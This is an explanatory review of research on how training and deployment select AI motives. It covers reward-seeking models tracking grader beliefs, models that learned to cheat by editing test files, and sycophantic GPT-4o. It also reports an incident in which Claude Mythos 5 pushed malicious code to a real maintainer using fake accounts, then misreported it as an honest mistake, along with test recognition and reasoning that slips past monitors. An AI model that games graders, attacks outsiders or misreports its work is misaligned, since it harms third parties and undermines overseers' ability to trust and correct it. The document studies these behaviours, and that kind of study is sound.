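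The documents have to describe two authorities with conflicting preferences, because a model told only about the grader's preferences may assume that everyone shares them. The researchers also avoided stating these preferences in the prompt, since capable models tend to recognise that as a test. One model given such a prompt reasoned that it should side with users because graders would reward that.

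To check the method, they first trained three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b, one to please a grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The method identified the right authority for the grader and leadership versions on all four sets of coding tasks. For the user version, it identified the right authority on only one of the four sets when the rival was the grader. They attribute this to weak training of that version, and the original model already leaned towards the grader.

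They then applied the method to OpenAI's o3 at four stages of a capabilities-focused training run that included no safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the grader's influence on the model grew from the earliest stage to the latest, relative to that of users, OpenAI's leadership and European law. The relative influence of the other authorities changed much less. The growth was clear on two of the four main sets of tasks and uncertain on the other two.

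Another experiment concerned honesty instead of coding style. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, but it could complete its task only by using that tool.

| Stage of training | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finished tasks | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late model gave both the most honest and the least honest results of the four cases, depending on what it predicted would score well. Its 87 percent rate was close to its rate before reading any of the documents, which suggests it already acted as if finishing the task was what counted. The gap widened in the same way in a second test, where models could falsify figures in a report to a regulator.

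The late model wasn't following a norm, as defined here, even when it kept its promise, because its honesty depended on the expected reward. Developers may still find such a motive useful, because a model that believes the grader rewards honesty is honest most of the time and can remain so as long as it expects competent checking. The danger is in work that nobody can check well, where an answer that only looks correct gets the same score as one that is correct.

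Training on cheating seems to make a model's behaviour depend more on its beliefs about the grader. Redwood Research supplied two models that had learned to pass coding tasks by editing the files that tested them. In one comparison of coding styles, beliefs about the grader shifted behaviour by an average of 33 percentage points in the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 in its cheating version. For the other model, Kimi K2.5, the shift grew only from 2 to 15 points. The documents used in the experiment never mentioned the cheat these models had learned, so the models had apparently learned something broader than that one trick. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* describes the same drift in current models, whose ways of cheating on tasks increasingly resemble fitness-seeking but remain somewhat incoherent.

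Højmark and colleagues acknowledge that the trend over training rests on a single run of a single model family. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to repeat the study with Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. Olmo's training may never have produced reward-seeking, or the documents may have failed to change what Olmo acted on. Højmark and colleagues needed many attempts to get their own documents to work and warn that a null result on a new model is hard to interpret, which limits the method's use as a safety check.

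### What varied training favours

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, offers a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. One such pressure may be the variety of training tasks, which companies keep increasing. *Physics of RL*, a toy model from March 2026, explores the hypothesis that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely.

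Training on more kinds of task plausibly favors the habit of working out what the grader wants over habits that help with only one kind of task. If a training run makes 10,000 updates spread evenly over 10 kinds of task, each narrow habit can be reinforced by 1,000 of them. With 1,000 kinds of task, that number falls to 10. Working out what the grader wants is useful in every task, so all 10,000 updates can reinforce it in either case.

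*Physics of RL* also suggests that reward-seeking can come to dominate even when it starts with a low probability, provided training is diverse enough. On logarithmic scales, the boundary between runs where it dominated and runs where it didn't was nearly a straight line, so each tenfold drop in starting probability meant that diversity had to increase by roughly the same factor. If real training behaves like this, a strong prior towards good motives would delay reward-seeking but not rule it out.

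However, varied training helps any general motive, not only reward-seeking. Doing what the user actually wants also applies to every task, so if graders reward it everywhere, all 10,000 updates reinforce it too. It falls behind reward-seeking only on tasks where the grading is wrong, so the prediction is most worrying for companies that add tasks faster than they can check the grading. Varied training seldom reinforces a rule that matters in few tasks, such as not deceiving suppliers, unless the rule is part of a broader commitment to honesty.

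### Teaching reasons instead of cases

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov et al., Anthropic, May 2026) compared ways of giving a model such a wider commitment, using older Claude models and a test built from fictional dilemmas in which the model could misbehave. Training on cases like those in the test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits. Training a model to advise people on their own ethical dilemmas, which is quite a different task, cut its misbehaviour on the test to about zero. Stories about AIs that behave well also helped, as did documents about the model's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why.

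Training on cases seems to have produced a narrow motive, like those in Mallen and Shlegeris's mixtures, while training on reasons produced something that applied more widely. Wider application would help a rule survive in new tasks. But good test results don't establish which motive a model has, as the o3 experiment showed. A reward-seeking model could treat a constitution as a detailed guide to what graders like. Højmark and colleagues fear that alignment training would change such a model's beliefs about what earns reward but not its preference for reward.

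Rewarding good conduct directly can also improve a model's behavior beyond the situations it was trained on. Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, repeated an OpenAI study that used reinforcement learning on realistic scenarios to strengthen traits such as truthfulness and willingness to accept correction. They trained the open model GPT-OSS-20B for 100 rounds, with 16 attempts at each of 32 prompts per round. It improved in areas that the training hadn't covered and on general alignment tests, and it became more resistant to prompts that pressed it to adopt a bad character. Two other models improved much less. Samyani and Jozdien suspect that their training data was too weak for those models, or that newer models had less room to improve.

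These experiments study restraint that someone deliberately rewards or teaches. None of them combined that training with a long, flawed training run that discouraged restraint, and whether a rule survives depends on which of the two has the stronger effect.

### Motives that end with the task

A reward-seeker may care only about its score on the current task, which limits its goal in time. In comments on the behavioural selection model, its author expects fitness-seekers' unwanted aims to be more limited in time and resources than schemers' aims, and considers schemers far more dangerous. But a reward-seeker may still be ruthless until the task ends, like the chair-buying agent before its Friday deadline. It could, for example, deceive a grader or disable a monitor to raise its score.

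Redwood Research's March 2026 proposal, *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences*, starts by observing that such aims can take very little to satisfy. If an AI wants a high score, its developer can simply give it one. The proposal compares this with hunger. Hunger didn't evolve to make people good, but a well-fed person has no need to steal food, so most societies try to let people eat without breaking the law.

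The developer first has to find out what the AI wants and how much of it is enough. It offers the AI a series of real choices between a guaranteed benefit for cooperating and a 99 percent chance of whatever the AI most wants among the things the developer can easily provide, with a neutral outcome otherwise. The developer adjusts the guaranteed benefit until the AI is roughly indifferent. It then provides that amount after every task unless it catches the AI undermining the developer's control, and it may add a small bonus for good work. The benefit could be a training update with full reward, applied to a copy of the AI that nobody will use.

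Suppose that getting everything it wants that takes few resources to provide is worth 1 to the AI, and being caught is worth 0. If the AI trusts the developer completely, cooperation is worth 0.99, so seizing control is attractive only if the chance of success is above 99 percent. If the AI thinks the developer has only a 50 percent chance of keeping its side of the deal, the threshold drops to 49.5 percent. An AI that expects cooperation to bring it a tenth of what it wants would try to seize control at any chance above 10 percent. The satiable agent with a much richer rival had a similar problem.

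Guaranteeing an AI a high score might also make it more useful. An AI that mostly wants to help, but also wants a high score, may hand in safety research that looks better than it is. If it will get the score anyway, its wish to help is more likely to determine what it does. This could matter most for work that people can't check.

A company cannot easily satisfy some of an AI's unwanted aims, such as a wish to control the model that the company actually uses. Satisfying only the easy ones can make matters worse. If nine-tenths of an AI's unwanted motivation is a desire for reward and one-tenth is a desire for power, satisfying the first leaves power as the main thing the AI still wants. It would still fear losing its reward, which gives some protection until it becomes confident that it could take power.

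The proposal's author tried a rough version on Claude Opus 4.6, offering it a choice between a $50 donation to charity, plus $5 for good work, and a 90 percent chance of something it might want more. In one of two trials the model reluctantly took the donation, and in the other it declined to choose. It mostly denied having such preferences. Two conversations can't show whether the denials were true, and a model might deny these preferences because it expects developers to disapprove of them.

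### Do bounded motives last as training broadens?

An AI whose motive is limited to one task still has to plan for as long as that task lasts. If training moves from ten-minute coding problems to six-month projects, a reward-seeker has to plan six months ahead, and gathering money, access and allies may then help it score well. Its goal still ends with the project, but for most of that time it has the same reasons to seek resources as an agent with no deadline.

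Training puts little direct pressure on what an agent wants to happen after the task ends. An agent with longer-term aims loses reward if it sacrifices the current task to them, but otherwise earns as much as an agent without them. Mallen and Shlegeris mention one process that would favour motives limited to the task. A schemer that only pursues reward during training never uses its distant goal, and that goal may weaken until only the desire for reward is left. Shared memories that carry aims from one task to the next work against this, as do graders who judge each step by its contribution to a distant result.

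Training puts more direct pressure on an aim that the developer can satisfy. Redwood Research expects that an AI that already has 99 percent of what it wants may become lazy, for instance by giving up after its code fails several times. The developer would then train it to try harder, which could make it care more about the remaining 1 percent, so that what the developer was giving it would no longer be enough. Redwood Research calls this "hedonic adaptation" and thinks there may be an unavoidable trade-off between safety and trying hard. A satisficer faces the same problem under any grader that rewards performance above the level the satisficer aims for.

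Developers' tests can also remove bounded motives by mistake. A reward-seeker accepts the offer in an honest test and reveals itself, while a schemer refuses it and passes. A developer that discards every model that accepts will, over many generations, tend to keep models with intended motives and any undetected schemers. Rewarding a reward-seeker for revealing itself would remove its reason to hide, even if the developer then does not release it.

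## Evidence from deployed systems and the people who choose them

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update of GPT-4o, the model that ran most of ChatGPT at the time, and withdrew it within days. OpenAI had trained the update partly on users' approval. Its replies flattered people, validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the update's training, testing and release, and so shows several stages of selection in one real product.

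During reinforcement learning, OpenAI scores each reply on several signals, such as whether it is correct, helpful and safe and whether users like it. The update added a signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. A thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users sometimes favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that this signal and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

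Invented numbers illustrate how that can happen. Suppose a frank reply scores 0.9 on the main signal and pleases 60 percent of users, while a flattering reply scores 0.7 and pleases 90 percent. If user approval has weight w and the main signal has weight 1 − w, the flattering reply scores higher overall once w exceeds 0.4. If engineers tested three changes that each moved 0.15 of the weight to approval, the frank reply would stay ahead in each separate test, but the flattering reply would come out ahead once all three were combined.

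Most of OpenAI's checks before release favoured the update. Its standard evaluations looked good, but none of those required for release measured flattery. A small group of users tried the model and seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI overruled them because of the users' response. OpenAI finished the release on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it could see the problem and changed the system prompt, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version. In its first statement, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

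Selection by user approval conflicted with the company's own design here, and the design prevailed within four days. OpenAI could act quickly because anyone reading the replies can notice flattery. The episode is much weaker evidence about the market, since OpenAI withdrew the update before customers had time to show whether they would leave. OpenAI also reports no result from retraining the model without the thumbs signal, so any estimate of how much that signal contributed is an informed guess. OpenAI has since added tests for flattery to its release process and promised to let behaviour problems block a launch, which changes the criteria later models must meet to be released.

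### A model that users wanted back

Users can also keep a model in service after its developer wants to drop it. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users protested, some of them as if they had lost a friend, and within days OpenAI gave paying subscribers the old model back. It didn't retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT until February 2026. GPT-4o fits one of Hendrycks's examples of a selfish AI, which is an AI so charming that its users object to its removal.

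The protesters wanted the ordinary GPT-4o, not the April update, so their loyalty doesn't prove that they wanted flattery. They may have missed its tone, or disliked a sudden change to something they used every day. The protest also kept that one model available for about six more months, but users' attachment to a model shapes later models only if developers build the same qualities into them. OpenAI did make GPT-5's tone warmer that August. It's hard to say whether to call this selection by customers or a designer listening to customers, and in this case both descriptions predict the same thing.

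### Buyers who prefer a dishonest agent

Flattery affects the person who chose the product, but dishonesty towards somebody else can benefit that person. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) paid people to report ten die rolls, from one cent for a 1 to six cents for a 6. The rolls added up to 35, so honest reporting earned 35 cents and reporting ten sixes earned 60. Some participants reported the rolls themselves. Others left the reporting to a simple program, which they instructed in one of three ways.

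| How participants reported the rolls | Share who chose honesty |
|---|---|
| Themselves | 95% |
| By writing a rule for each number | About 75% |
| By choosing example data to train the program | About 50% |
| By setting a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

In the first study, the researchers assigned 597 people to report or delegate. In the second, 801 people could decline to delegate. The results were nearly the same. Only one of the dial's seven settings counted as honest, so careless choices would also have lowered the last figure. But the pattern held when the researchers compared the reported numbers instead.

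Köbis and colleagues attribute the pattern to moral discomfort, which is lower for someone who can turn a dial towards profit without telling a machine to lie. Hendrycks expects instructions to become vaguer as people hand over more work. If that happens, requests like these should become more common. In the experiment, however, about half of the participants delegated whatever the interface, although the researchers had predicted that more would delegate when they didn't have to spell out the lie.

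In a further study, 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language for human and AI agents, and asked both to cheat about equally often. GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with 98 percent of requests for full cheating, and Llama 3.3 with 79 percent. In another task, agents declared income subject to a 35 percent tax that went to the Red Cross, and the AI agents complied with about 60 percent of requests for full cheating. Human agents complied with roughly 25 to 40 percent of such requests across the two tasks, even though they lost money by refusing.

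Developers can lower these rates. The most effective of six safeguards was a sentence at the end of the user's instructions that forbade any misreporting of the rolls. With general reminders about fairness, the three newer models still cheated most of the time in the die-roll task. A company would therefore have to write a prohibition for each task, and customers who want the cheating might prefer a supplier that doesn't. All four models are now old, so current models may comply at different rates.

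What people want from an agent probably changes more slowly. In a supplementary study, participants who saw agents' past reports before choosing one preferred dishonest agents, whether human or machine. They were more likely to choose a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest human. Visible honesty helped agents in the models of evolving preferences because trading partners could recognise it, but it put off these participants because they gained from dishonest reports.

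The stakes were 25 cents, the money came from a research budget, and nobody had to deal with the agent again. A firm might worry that an agent willing to cheat suppliers would cheat the firm too. After trying delegation, 74 percent of people said they would rather do the task themselves next time, including most of those who had cheated.

*Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* describes an experiment by Hamman, Lowenstein and Weber in which people who could choose a human agent to divide money for them tended to pick one who would donate least. In the paper's own experiment, however, delegating to artificial agents made people more cooperative. The experiment used a game in which everyone in a group risks a loss if the members contribute too little between them, so a selfish agent is a poor choice because its owner shares the loss. The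 paper also cites work by Cohn and colleagues, who found that people cheat about three times as much when they deal with a machine as when they deal with a person, and that dishonest people prefer the machine. A supplier that uses an honest AI agent to deal with customers may therefore attract dishonest ones.

### Cars that would sacrifice their passengers

Two members of the die-roll team, Jean-François Bonnefon and Iyad Rahwan, had found this conflict earlier in work with Azim Shariff on self-driving cars. Their 2016 paper, *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*, reported a series of online surveys. In one, 76 percent of participants thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. Participants wanted other people to buy such cars but preferred a car that protected its passengers for themselves. They were also less willing to buy a self-driving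 car if the law required it to make the sacrifice.

People can therefore approve of one design and buy the opposite one. If buyers choose freely, cars that protect their passengers spread, even though most buyers would rather live among the other kind. A law that binds every manufacturer removes the other kind's disadvantage in the market, but it could slow the replacement of human drivers, who may be more dangerous than either design. These findings come from hypothetical questions about a dilemma that hardly any driver faces. The die-roll study let people earn money from their choices, but only very small amounts.

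### What purchases could reveal

Neither experiment measured whether customers renewed or cancelled contracts. Real sales would be better evidence, but they are hard to interpret because AI products differ in price, speed and ability as well as conduct. If a model that refuses fewer requests sells better, customers may prefer fewer refusals, or the model may be more capable. A firm could separate these explanations by offering similar customers versions of one model that differ only in how often they refuse, or in how openly they report failures. It could then compare renewals after a year, rather than repeat OpenAI's mistake of relying on same-day ratings.

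Hadfield and Koh consider it an open question how competition shapes the agents that companies train and deploy, and they think economists have the tools to answer it. They mention that an agent's value to one buyer depends on which agents other buyers have, which a simple comparison would miss. An honest purchasing agent might lose customers in a market where suppliers ignore reputation and gain them once suppliers' own agents start checking it, so a result from one year might not hold in the next.

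Buyers can also adjust a commercial model with their own data or modify one whose weights are public, so a developer that trains a model to refuse decides only how it behaves at first. The number of modified copies on a download site would be a poor measure of demand, since one popular copy may get more use than thousands that people try once. Until someone measures use and renewals, the targeting accuracy in Lo and Zhao's model remains a guess for AI products.

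### An attack during a safety test

Developers base their choices on tests as well as sales. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, was running cybersecurity challenges in which a model had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The model had internet access, and the filters that normally block dangerous operations were off. After failing to solve one challenge by the permitted methods, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 searched the software site GitHub and chose a project maintained by a real person with no connection to the test.

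XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the model submitted malicious code to the project and used fake accounts to press for its approval. When an outside developer warned that the code was malicious, the model called the problem an "honest mistake" and tried to add the code again. It stopped only when it reached its output limit. The maintainer never approved the code. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions in 9 of its 43 runs.

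The model's task was to retrieve one piece of data, after which it would be finished. This limited goal did not restrict the methods the model used to reach it, as was also the case for the chair-buying agent before its Friday deadline.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports a simulated replay of the attack, starting just before the model submitted its code. The researchers edited the model's summary of its earlier work, adding up to 16 clarifications that the maintainer was real and unconnected with the test. With all 16, Mythos 5 continued the attack in every run, although when it was asked directly in the same situation, it usually answered that attacking would harm a real person. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

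Asking a model about its conduct is therefore a poor way to select for good conduct. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that all five models cheated in another set of AISI's cybersecurity tests, and most did not admit it when asked.

Mythos 5 often justified the attack by saying that the maintainer was simulated. One reason it gave was a project file that indicated the use of AI coding tools, which many real programmers use. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of invalid reason, all supporting the conclusion that the maintainer was not real. They suspect that training favoured reasoning that reaches whatever conclusion helps to finish the task. They had no access to the training process, so their evidence is indirect.

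If they are right, selection can produce concealment without any intent to conceal. This avoids Boudry and Friederich's objection that the argument about hidden selfishness is circular, since a model that concludes its victim is imaginary has nothing to hide. In a similar incident at Anthropic, the company's monitor would probably have missed the attack because the model's invalid reasoning made its actions look acceptable. A developer that removes every model its monitor catches would keep the ones that reason this way.

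### Better conduct or better test-taking

Järviniemi and colleagues also tested eight models on 100 similar simulated challenges in which attacking an outsider was the tempting shortcut.

| Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Main reason it gave for holding back |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
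| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |

GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 both have perfect scores, so a buyer who saw only the scores couldn't tell them apart. Their written reasoning suggests that GPT-5.5 mostly found the attack too difficult, while Opus 5.5 mostly rejected it. Restraint based on difficulty may disappear as models become more capable, which might partly explain the difference between GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

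The two companies' models moved in opposite directions, although both companies sell to much the same customers. Market pressure alone is a poor explanation of either trend, and how each company trains its models probably matters more. The comparison is imperfect because GPT-6 Astra's reasoning included a statement in 89 percent of runs that its tools were returning made-up results, and the model might act differently if it took the situation to be real. The attacks still violated its instructions.

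Claude models released after Mythos 5 attacked far less, but they also suspected much more often that they were in an alignment test, which checks whether a model behaves as its developer intends. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2 percent of runs. Anthropic suggests that better training may have contributed to the decline in attacks, but the institute can't rule out that the newer models behaved well because they recognised the test.

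If Mythos 5.1 were exactly as willing to attack as Mythos 5, but never attacked once it recognised a test, it would have to recognise the test in about 99.5 percent of runs to bring the rate down from 60 to 0.3 percent. That is a very high rate of recognition, so some real improvement seems likely. But a model can recognise a test without writing so in its reasoning. When the researchers asked Mythos 5 afterwards what the exercise was for, it said 45 percent of the time that it was an alignment test. In earlier work on Claude models, UK AISI found that the models could reliably distinguish such tests from ordinary use when prompted to.

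The two explanations may also share a cause. Training a model to consider who could get hurt before it acts may also make it more likely to detect signs that a situation is staged. A useful next step would be to compare old and new models on tasks copied so closely from ordinary work that neither detects a test.

Anthropic was trying to change its models, as Boudry expected laboratories to do. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published a month after the incidents became public, attributes them to poor operational security and two alignment faults: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task. Deliberate repair can still involve selection for passing tests, because engineers need some test to tell whether the repair has worked.

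A company can also release a model despite a bad test result. UK AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before its public release. *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reported more attacks than from OpenAI's earlier models, but OpenAI still released it. UK AISI had switched off the filters that normally block such activity, so the released product was safer than the tested model. But a company that relies on filters has less need to change the model's disposition, which can then pass to the model's successors.

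### Aims passed on in notes

An agent on a long task has to summarise its earlier work because it can keep only a limited amount of text in view. During the July incident, Mythos 5 wrote a summary that described real people as "personas", and it then continued working from that mistake. Agents that share notes could pass a mistaken belief or a harmful aim to one another in the same way, with no change to the underlying model. A separate incident in 2026 makes this possibility more pressing. Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances where Anthropic's Mythos, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried* mentions that OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Outside investigators examined how the agents collaborated in that attack as well as how each one reasoned. Spreading through notes would count as selection only if agents preferred some notes for their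 results, such as those of the agent that had got furthest, and a single attack can't establish that they do.

### Models that companies hold back

A developer can also refuse to sell a model that customers would buy. Anthropic offers Mythos 5 only through Project Glasswing, an invitation-only programme for defensive cybersecurity, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. The public can buy its sibling, Fable 5, which has safety filters that Mythos 5 lacks. Anthropic gives up some sales, but far fewer than if it had withheld both models, so the decision is only modest evidence that a company will put safety ahead of revenue. It is clearer evidence that people can choose to keep a capable system rare, at least while one company controls the weights.

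Holding a model back also gives its developer time to find faults, provided somebody uses it in the meantime. Anthropic reviewed the alignment of an earlier model, Mythos Preview, for 24 hours before letting it work as an agent more widely inside the company. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* notes that the most worrying behaviour emerged only later, during monitored use by staff. A day of testing couldn't reproduce long tasks on a network. The institute concludes that control should depend less on a single test before release and more on gradual deployment, live monitoring and repeated decisions about whether to continue. Under that approach, a disposition that appears in a model only after weeks of work could still lead its developer to withdraw it.

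Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which also covers unreleased models, lists as one limitation that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. Outside testers might catch what a company's own tests miss, but they depend on the company for access. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, September 2026) reported that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to the UK institute. When developers decide which models outsiders may test, published results can look good partly because outsiders didn't examine some of the models.
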